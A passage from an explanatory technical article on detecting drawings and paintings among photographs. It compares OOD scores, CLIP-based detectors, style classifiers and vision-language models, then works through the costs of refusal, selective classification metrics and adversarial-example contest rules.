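With this threshold, the fine-tuned classifier accepted 44% of the natural images in the test set, at a precision of 95%. The test set holds 1,000 natural images, 1,000 renditions and 1,000 ambiguous images, so the classifier accepted about 440 natural images and some 23 of the others. It rejected almost 99% of the renditions and ambiguous images, but also about 560 natural images.

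This trade-off suits someone who has 200 million images and can discard most of them, but it would be unsuitable for a photo service whose users expect their pictures to be accepted. Detector papers usually fix the opposite quantity, accepting 95% of in-distribution images regardless of how many other images are accepted by mistake.

Most of the difficulty comes from borderline images. At its ordinary setting, the density-ratio classifier found 77% of the validation set's renditions with a precision of 77%. It therefore flagged about 1,000 images, about 230 of them wrongly. It flagged only 2% of the 1,000 natural images, or about 20, so roughly 210 of the 230 mistakes must have been images that the annotator had labelled ambiguous. Users who don't mind losing collages and half-stylised photographs can relax the threshold considerably.

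The strict setting also makes the ambiguous group swell, because the team put an image there whenever its two classifiers disagreed.

| Collection and setting | Natural | Ambiguous | Rendition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M, ordinary | 60.7% | 25.4% | 13.9% |
| LAION-200M, strict | 28.4% | 63.7% | 7.9% |
| ImageNet training set, ordinary | 89.2% | 9.6% | 1.2% |
| ImageNet training set, strict | 36.0% | 63.6% | 0.4% |

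At the strict setting, nearly two-thirds of ImageNet's training images were labelled ambiguous, mostly because the classifiers weren't sure enough to place them. When the annotator checked 1,000 ImageNet validation images by hand, only 50 were ambiguous. For the same reason, the 0.4% of training images identified as renditions is a minimum. The hand-checked sample had 16 renditions, or 1.6%. At these rates, an ImageNet classifier has seen at least 5,000 renditions and perhaps 20,000, compared with more than a million photographs.

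### When the training data already include art

Even by the strict count, LAION-200M contains about 16 million renditions, more than 300 times the number of images in ImageNet-Sketch. For a model trained on such a collection, a sketch of a horse is at most rare, like a photograph of an uncommon animal. A detector that perfectly measured how much an image differs from the training data would therefore let most drawings through.

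Filtering near-copies of the test images out of the training data doesn't make paintings and sketches new to a model, because it can still have seen thousands of other pencil drawings of animals, for example. Some of the same researchers had earlier removed images from LAION-200M that closely resembled those in several ImageNet test sets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. At least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions.

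Users of many commercial models can't check whether the training data included paintings or sketches. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *OODBench* that most leading vision-language models have closed training data, and they call the border between in-distribution and out-of-distribution for such models "ill-defined". They propose asking instead whether a model has learned a concept well enough. Under their definition, an object is OOD if it plays little part in the scene or appears in a form far from its typical one. A crude doodle might therefore count as OOD, though a careful drawing probably wouldn't.

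To find out how much CLIP's performance depends on the art in its training data, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the strict classifiers to extract two datasets: LAION-Natural, with 57 million natural images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. They then trained smaller versions of CLIP from scratch. The table compares three training sets of 57 million images each. Accuracy is averaged over test sets from which the team had removed images of the wrong style.

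| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 41 million natural images, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images was if anything slightly higher. The accuracy ratio between models trained on natural images and on random images stayed about the same as training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding photographs alone doesn't seem to close the gap. CLIP therefore copes with drawings largely because it has seen drawings, and language and scale contribute less to this ability than is commonly believed.

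These experiments measured classification, not detection. A CLIP trained on LAION-Natural would still be an interesting basis for a detector, because "drawing" and "unlike the training data" would again mean nearly the same thing. Its poor accuracy on drawings suggests that they match their class names weakly, and a weak match usually produces a low score.

### Maximum concept matching

CLIP has two parts, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. Ming and colleagues proposed maximum concept matching (MCM) in 2022, which uses both parts to detect new classes without any training. It needs only the names of the known classes, each placed in a phrase such as "a photo of a horse".

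If s_i is the cosine similarity between the image and the phrase for class i, the score is

score = max_i exp(s_i / τ) / Σ_c exp(s_c / τ)

where τ is a temperature. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models*, give the underlying probability in this form. It is the maximum softmax probability again, with similarities to phrases in place of logits.

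Here are three invented images and their similarities to "horse", "donkey" and "bicycle", with τ = 0.05.

| Image | Similarities | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a horse | 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Sketch of a horse | 0.25, 0.20, 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Photograph of a teapot | 0.20, 0.19, 0.18 | 0.40 |

The sketch fits the phrase less well, perhaps partly because the phrase contains the word "photo", but it still matches "horse" better than a teapot does. A threshold of 0.5 would keep the sketch and flag the teapot, as full-spectrum detection requires. The score doesn't measure style specifically, so a photograph that is hard to classify could easily score 0.62 too.

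Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Category-Extensible Out-of-Distribution Detection via Hierarchical Context Descriptions*, compared MCM with detectors that adapt CLIP to ImageNet. One of these is their own method, CATEX. It leaves CLIP unchanged but learns two phrases for each class, made of numbers instead of words: one for the class itself, and one for things that resemble it without belonging to it. It learns the second from artificial near-misses. An image's match s_k with the class phrase then shrinks if its match s′_k with the near-miss phrase is strong:

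r_k = s_k · exp(s_k) / (exp(s_k) + exp(s′_k))

The table shows how well several methods separate images of ImageNet's classes from photographs of other things (plants and animals, two sets of scenes, and textures). Each cell gives the AUROC, then the catch rate with the threshold set to accept 95% of that column's known images.

| Method | Accept ImageNet photographs | Accept ImageNet-R | Accept ImageNet-Sketch |
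|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, no training | 90.6%, 56% | 89.5%, 47% | 80.7%, 26% |
| CATEX, learned phrases | 93.5%, 70% | 89.8%, 48% | 80.7%, 25% |
| NPOS, fine-tuned CLIP | 91.2%, 62% | 82.7%, 24% | 71.6%, 17% |
| Softmax, fine-tuned CLIP | 80.6%, 33% | 75.1%, 18% | 58.5%, 8% |
| Energy, fine-tuned CLIP | 88.9%, 52% | 68.4%, 10% | 54.3%, 4% |

With networks trained only on ImageNet, every detector in *ImageNet-OOD* tended to score a photograph of an unknown object as more familiar than a sketch of a known one. MCM scores the sketch as more familiar about four times in five. The two studies used different photographs of unknown objects, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but the table also includes a more direct comparison. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet's photographs barely changed its accuracy on sketches (45.2%, against 47.4% without it), but the energy score deteriorated so far that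 it caught fewer unfamiliar photographs than random scores would. CLIP could still use what it had learned about drawings to name them, even though the detector no longer scored them as familiar.

MCM's performance drops substantially on sketches. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024) found a similar drop, with an AUROC of 82.3% and a catch rate of 30%. The paper links the drop to accuracy, because MCM's score falls when CLIP is less sure which class a restyled image belongs to. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) supports this link. Among CLIP models trained on data from the same source, those that classified more accurately also detected OOD images better, and the source of the data mattered more than the amount.

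ImageNet-R looks easier than it is because it covers only 200 classes, and detection is easier with fewer class names. With ordinary photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, MCM's AUROC was 94.9%, so a fairer estimate of the drop in AUROC from the change of style is about 5 points, not 1.

The photographs to be flagged have problems as well. *NegRefine* (2025) cites a manual check that found ImageNet classes in 59.5% of the images sampled from Places, one of the scene sets, and 25.6% of those from Textures. The benchmark counts a detector as wrong when it correctly accepts those images. The absolute figures in the table are therefore probably too low, though the comparison between columns should be less affected.

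### Later CLIP detectors

Most successors to MCM add descriptions of what an image might show instead of a known class.

- *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (2023) trains CLIP to understand phrases such as "a photo of no horse". On ImageNet photographs it improved on MCM's average AUROC by at least 2.3 points and on its catch rate by at least 11.6.
- NegLabel, the method of *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection*, compares the image with a large number of words unrelated to the known classes. An image that matches those words better than the class names gets a low score.
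- EOE, from *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), has a language model suggest the names of likely unknown classes.

The papers on NegLabel and EOE report that their methods still perform well on ImageNet-Sketch, where MCM deteriorates, and *CLIPScope* (2024) claims results comparable to NegLabel's on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. A plausible explanation is that a sketched horse may match "horse" only weakly, but it matches "teapot" or "lighthouse" even more weakly, so the comparison still favours the known class.

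NegLabel doesn't always beat MCM. *COOkeD* (2025) tested both with known classes unlike those that CLIP usually handles, such as types of texture, and NegLabel often did worse, especially when the unknown images were similar to the known ones. If the known classes were artistic, such as "etching" and "woodcut", NegLabel's extra words might help just as little.

*T-QPM* (Naiknaware and Sekeh, 2026) trains a detector to give each photograph and a corrupted copy of it the same score. It penalises any difference between the two scores, |S(x) − S(x̃)|, so if the photograph scores 0.8 and its noisy copy 0.6, the penalty is 0.2. The same penalty should teach a detector to ignore style if the noisy copies are replaced with repainted ones.

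All of this work includes ImageNet-Sketch among the images to accept, so a better result means that fewer sketches get flagged. Newer CLIP detectors of this kind are therefore likely to be worse at catching art.

### Asking a vision-language model

An alternative is to ask a vision-language model whether the image is a photograph, a painting or a sketch. Benchmarks now include such questions. For example, a question in the "Image Style" task of *MMBench-Live* (2026) asks whether a picture with visible brushstrokes is a photograph, an oil painting, a pencil sketch or a 3D render.

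*MONET* (2026) introduces a large open dataset for training image generators and labels every image in it by style. It first tried using CLIP to match images to style names without further training, but found this unreliable because CLIP tended to confuse what an image shows with how it was made. It then switched to Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open vision-language model with about 8 billion parameters. The model's instructions list 15 styles in three families (photography, traditional or digital art, and utility or design) and allow "other" when none fits.

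Mayilvahanan's CLIP-based classifiers probably succeeded despite this because they had learned from 13,000 labelled examples. When the team skipped the training and compared each image's CLIP features with the average for each label, they found only 12% of the renditions in the test set at the strict setting, compared with 41% for density ratios. Evidently, CLIP's features contain information about style, but extracting it reliably requires labelled examples. *MONET* also needed finer distinctions than the one between natural images and renditions.

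It is hard to establish how often vision-language models answer the plain three-way question correctly. The nearest recent figures are for harder questions. *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (2026) tested whether models could name the historical style of paintings from five early modern styles. GPT-5 was right 69% of the time and Qwen3 71%, both from 2025, while the older LLaVA-1.5 was right 39% of the time. Rococo was hard for all the models, and GPT-5 scored 48% on it. These figures are weak evidence of how well models do the easier task, because a model that confuses Rococo with Baroque may still tell any painting from a photograph.

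*VLMs Need Words* (2026) gives a reason for caution about unfamiliar styles. Models had to pick which of several paintings shared the style of another, meaning the same artist had painted both. They generally did better when they could name the painters, as if they first turned each picture into a name and then compared the names. "Photograph", "painting" and "sketch" are common words, so models should be able to tell these apart, but they might do worse with a medium that has no familiar name.

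The wording of the definition also determines which images count as photographs. *MONET* instructs its model to recognise photographs by traces of the camera, such as grain and background blur, so a photograph of a painting gets a different label from the painting itself. *MMBench-Live* separates photographs from 3D renders, whereas the texture rule of Mayilvahanan and colleagues groups high-quality renders with photographs. Changing the definition for a vision-language model means rewriting a sentence, whereas a trained classifier needs thousands of images relabelled.

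### Cost, labels and unseen styles

| Approach | What it needs beforehand | Extra work per image | A style it hasn't met |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD score on a photo classifier | photographs with class labels | almost none for the simplest scores | every drawing is new to it, and it misses many |
| Outlier exposure | the same, plus unlabelled outliers and a new round of training | almost none | depends on how closely the outliers resemble it |
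| Photograph-or-rendition classifier | about 13,000 images labelled by style | one run of a second network | good on new collections, little tested on new styles |
| MCM and its successors | a list of class names | one run of CLIP's image part | accepts it if the subject is recognisable |
| Question to a vision-language model | a written question | one run of a model with billions of parameters | depends on whether the answers offered fit it |

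For most purposes, the labelled classifier looks like the best option for the effort involved. With a few days of labelling and a few hours of computing, it achieved far higher catch rates than any OOD score has reached on DomainNet's sketches. A vision-language model could reduce the labelling further by sorting the training images, with people checking a sample. The smaller classifier could then handle the images that arrive each day.

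In theory, OOD scores still have the advantage that nobody has to foresee the styles. Trained classifiers can miss a style that is rare in their training examples. DomainNet's doodles, for example, are probably rare on the web, and one version of Mayilvahanan's fine-tuned CLIP, trained to separate natural images from everything else, misclassified 52% of them as natural. When trained on equal numbers of each group, that version misclassified only 4%, so the failure was avoidable, but only for someone who had thought to test on doodles. The style-trained networks of Long and colleagues gave similarly mixed results on styles left out of their training.

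## What happens when a detector decides which images a classifier refuses?

The detector mostly refuses good photographs, because photographs usually far outnumber drawings. Suppose people upload 9,800 photographs and 200 sketches to a photo classifier. A detector that accepts 95% of photographs and catches 37.5% of sketches, as Generalized ODIN did with DomainNet's sketches of known classes, would refuse 490 photographs and 75 sketches. Only about 13% of the refused images would be sketches, and the other 125 sketches would reach the classifier.

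The detector is still much better than chance. If it refused 565 images at random, only about 11 would be sketches. But a refused upload is most likely an ordinary photograph.

### The share of sketches and the threshold

If π is the share of sketches among the uploads, c is the catch rate and f is the share of photographs refused by mistake, then

share of refusals that are sketches = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

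The table keeps c at 37.5% and f at 5% and changes only the number of sketches.

| Sketches among 10,000 uploads | Photographs refused | Sketches refused | Sketches as a share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 498 | 15 | 3% |
| 200 | 490 | 75 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 375 | 45% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 1,875 | 88% |

Sketches must be about 12% of uploads before they make up half of the refusals. The same detector could therefore work tolerably for an art school's archive but badly for a holiday photo service.

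Hsu and colleagues report the catch rate at only one threshold, so the next table gives estimates for other thresholds, again with 200 sketches. The estimates assume that the scores of photographs and sketches form two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the catch rate at 95% acceptance is 37.5%. This implies an AUROC of about 83%, close to the 84.5% they measured.

| Photographs accepted | Photographs refused | Sketches refused | Sketches let through | Sketches as a share of refusals |
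|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98 | 32 | 168 | 25% |
| 95% | 490 | 75 | 125 | 13% |
| 90% | 980 | 104 | 96 | 10% |
| 80% | 1,960 | 137 | 63 | 7% |

Lowering the acceptance rate from 95% to 90% makes the classifier refuse 29 more sketches but also 490 more photographs, or about 17 photographs per sketch. A strict threshold makes sense only if accepting a sketch does a lot of harm.

A better detector helps more than a different threshold. On DomainNet, the style classifier of Mayilvahanan and colleagues accepted 97% of photographs and caught 98% of sketches. A detector with those rates would refuse 294 of 9,800 photographs and 196 of 200 sketches. Most refusals would still be photographs, but only 4 sketches would get through.

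### Several checks in a row

A system might run one check for style and another for new classes, and answer only if an image passes both. If each check accepts 95% of valid photographs and their mistakes are independent, together they accept 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Of the 9,800 photographs, they refuse about 956, compared with 490 for one check alone. Depending on how much their refusals overlap, the combined acceptance rate can range from 90%, if they never refuse the same photograph, to 95%, if they always do. To accept 95% overall, two independent checks would each have to accept about 97.5%.

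*SeNeDiF-OOD* (Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) tests a chain of four checks on images from MonuMAI, a public app that classifies a monument in a user's photograph as Hispanic-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance or Baroque. Users have sent it more than 11,700 pictures, including statues, artworks, ordinary buildings and repetitive patterns meant to fool it. The original app refuses an image only if it detects no architectural element, such as a pointed arch, but it often detects such elements in pictures of other things.

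The new filter accepts an image only if it passes all four checks.

| Check | Share of valid images accepted |
|---|---|
| Is it a colour image of a real-world scene? | 97.8% |
| Does it show a building? | 98.0% |
| Is the building a monument? | 94.2% |
| Is the monument in one of the four known styles? | 81.2% |

If the mistakes were independent, the chain would accept about 73% of valid images. It accepted 76.3%, so some of the mistakes probably overlap.

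The test set had 6,354 images from user uploads and Wikimedia, of which 1,038 showed monuments in a known style. The original app accepted 89.9% of those 1,038, but they made up only 41.3% of all the images it accepted. With the new filter, they made up 88.2%. The filter cut wrong acceptances from about 1,330 to roughly 100, but raised wrong refusals from about 105 to 247.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the mix of uploads. Only 16% of the test images were valid, and a live app might receive a much higher share. If 8,000 of 10,000 uploads showed monuments in a known style, the new filter would, at the same rates, let through about 40 unsuitable images instead of about 500, but refuse about 1,900 good photographs instead of about 800. Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues ran the filter on stored images rather than in the live app, so they could not observe how users react to refusals.

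The fourth check also shows how unreliable a threshold can be on new images. The team set it to accept 95% of a sample of known-style monuments, but it accepted only 81.2% in the test. An operator who expects the detector to refuse 5% of good photographs may find that it refuses several times as many.

The study doesn't report what share of drawings the checks refused, although it includes a figure drawing that passed the building check. The first check should refuse drawings, since they aren't images of real-world scenes. But the team's examples of what this check should refuse were handwritten digits and close-up textures, and a detailed drawing resembles neither.

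The chain shows why an image was refused. If an image fails the second check, the app can ask for a picture of a building. If it fails the fourth, experts can review it as a possible example of a new style. With a single OOD score, the app would refuse both images with no indication of which response is appropriate.

### When refusing a readable sketch is a cost

The calculations so far count every refused sketch as a success, even if the classifier would have labeled it correctly. Selective classification instead judges a system by how many images it labels and how many of those labels are wrong.

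A selective classifier, as *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) defines it, pairs a classifier with a confidence score and answers only if the score reaches a threshold. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = images answered / all images

selective risk = wrong answers / images answered

Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 90% of the 9,800 photographs and 40% of the 200 sketches. If it answers everything, it makes 980 + 120 = 1,100 mistakes, a risk of 11.0%. A perfect sketch detector would refuse all 200 sketches and no photographs, which would lower the risk to 10.0% at 98% coverage but discard 80 correct answers. A perfect error detector could instead refuse 200 images that the classifier gets wrong, whatever their style. This would lower the risk to 9.2% at the same coverage, without losing any correct answers.

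Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk too. Researchers plot one against the other and often summarise the curve by the area under it, known as AURC. To compute it, they rank N images from most to least confident and average the error rate over the top 1, top 2 and so on:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

If five answers in order of confidence are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the running error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their mean, the AURC, is about 0.20. Swapping the third and fourth images lowers it to 0.13, the best possible with two mistakes. Lower is better, and a confident mistake raises the AURC more than an unconfident one because it counts in every error rate from its rank onwards.

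A second measure, generalized risk, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all images, including those refused. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both measures. They can differ greatly when a system refuses many images. If it answers 100 of 10,000 images and gets 10 wrong, its selective risk is 10% but its generalized risk is only 0.1%. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) prefers a measure based on selective risk because generalized risk gives little weight to mistakes at low coverage. Selective risk directly measures how often the answers are wrong, which anyone relying on them needs to know.

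Neither measure includes the burden a refusal creates, which depends on what happens next. In the thyroid study, refused images go to a radiologist and do not count as correct diagnoses. A photo archive might need a person to label each refused picture, whereas a phone app can ask the user for another.

If the costs are known, a simple rule is to refuse an image when

chance of a wrong answer × cost of a wrong answer > cost of a refusal

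Suppose the classifier has a 70% chance of correctly naming a clear sketch of a horse. If a wrong label is ten times as bad as a refusal, the left side is 0.3 × 10 = 3 and the right side is 1, so the system should refuse. If a wrong label is only twice as bad, the left side is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the system should answer, even though a benchmark that treats all sketches as OOD would count a refusal as correct. If the collection is for photographs only, a correct label for the sketch has no value, and the system should refuse in either case.

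This rule needs accurate probabilities, while AURC depends only on the order of the scores. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure either the accuracy of the probabilities or the order of the scores, but not both. Measuring only the order is a problem for sketches because a classifier can be overconfident about them. If it assigns a 95% chance of being right to sketches it names correctly 40% of the time, the rule will accept many that it should refuse.

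### A contest in which detecting paintings gains nothing

The bird-or-bicycle contest that Brown and colleagues proposed is a form of selective classification with an opponent. A defender's classifier can answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. It may abstain on any image an attacker submits, but a single confident mistake breaks the defence. To rule out a classifier that always abstains, the organisers would test each one on a private set of clean photographs. It may abstain on at most 20% of these and must label the rest correctly.

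An attack counts only if every judge accepts the image, and their instructions exclude paintings but not photorealistic renderings. The table shows how these rules affect images that meet all the other requirements.

| Attacker's image | Classifier's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a bird | bicycle | defence broken |
| Photograph of a bird | abstains | defence holds |
| Photorealistic rendering of a bird | bicycle | defence broken |
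| Photorealistic rendering of a bird | abstains | defence holds |
| Painting of a bird | bicycle | defence holds, because the image doesn't count |
| Painting of a bird | abstains | defence holds |

The classifier's answer makes no difference for a painting, so a defender gains nothing by detecting paintings. A painting detector would even do some harm, because if it accepted 95% of clean photographs, the 5% it wrongly rejected would use up a quarter of the 20% allowance.

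Other kinds of OOD detection could help a great deal. Abstaining on an attack carries no penalty, so a sensible defender would refuse anything that differs from the clean photographs, including renderings, odd camera angles and strange lighting. But attackers get the complete code and the trained model, so they can try to fool the detector as well as the classifier. A detector that works on images not designed to fool it may therefore fail here.

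Half of the prize pool would go to the first defence to survive 90 days of attacks, and attackers would earn smaller sums for breaking defences in the meantime.

Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* invited entries for a warm-up to a full contest that seems never to have taken place. The warm-up used three fixed attacks: two that make small changes to pixels and one that rotates and shifts the image. Brown and colleagues' leaderboard gives accuracy at 80% coverage. An ordinary ImageNet network scored 100% on clean images but 1.6% on one of the pixel attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a defence that scored 100% on all three attacks.

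In April 2020, the organisers were checking this result and preparing to launch the contest, according to a status note preserved by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The project's code last changed in September 2020, and a listing from December 2025 shows no later activity.

The warm-up result is weak evidence about refusal in general, because the attacks were known in advance and included no change of style. Brown and colleagues had shown that fixed attacks are easy to beat. They wrote a few lines of code that added random noise to each image and hid the classifier's confidence, which stopped both pixel attacks completely. They called this defence uninteresting because it would not hold up against an attacker who adapted to it.

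### Later definitions and stylised images

Later work dropped the ban on depictions and instead compared each attack image with its original. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest in which about a hundred teams altered ImageNet photographs to fool a set of classifiers that could not abstain. In the final round, five people compared each successful image with the original, voted on whether it still showed the same thing, and rated its visual quality.

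Under these rules, a photograph altered to look like a painting could earn points as long as the subject stayed the same, though it would probably get a low quality rating. Quality affected the ranking so much that the team in second place had fooled the classifiers with only 46% of its images in the first round, compared with 95% for the team in fourth.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, give a formal definition. People must give the altered image x′ the same label as the original x, the classifier must get it wrong, and it must not look noticeably more or less altered than the originals:

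|average rating of x′ − average rating of x| ≤ Δ

Ratings run from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and the team set Δ at 0.2. In one of their experiments, unaltered photographs averaged 0.92, so attack images had to average between 0.72 and 1.12 to meet the standard. The team tested six published attacks with 346 participants, and none met it.

The comparison is with the images the system normally receives, which need not be photographs. Fazlija and colleagues say this extends the definition to stylised and other non-photorealistic images, although their experiments used only ImageNet photographs. If a system takes photographs, an attacker who turns one into an oil painting will fail the test because people can see the change. If it takes drawings, a subtly altered drawing can pass, but it has the same style as every legitimate upload. A style detector is therefore of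 little use in either system against attacks that pass the test.
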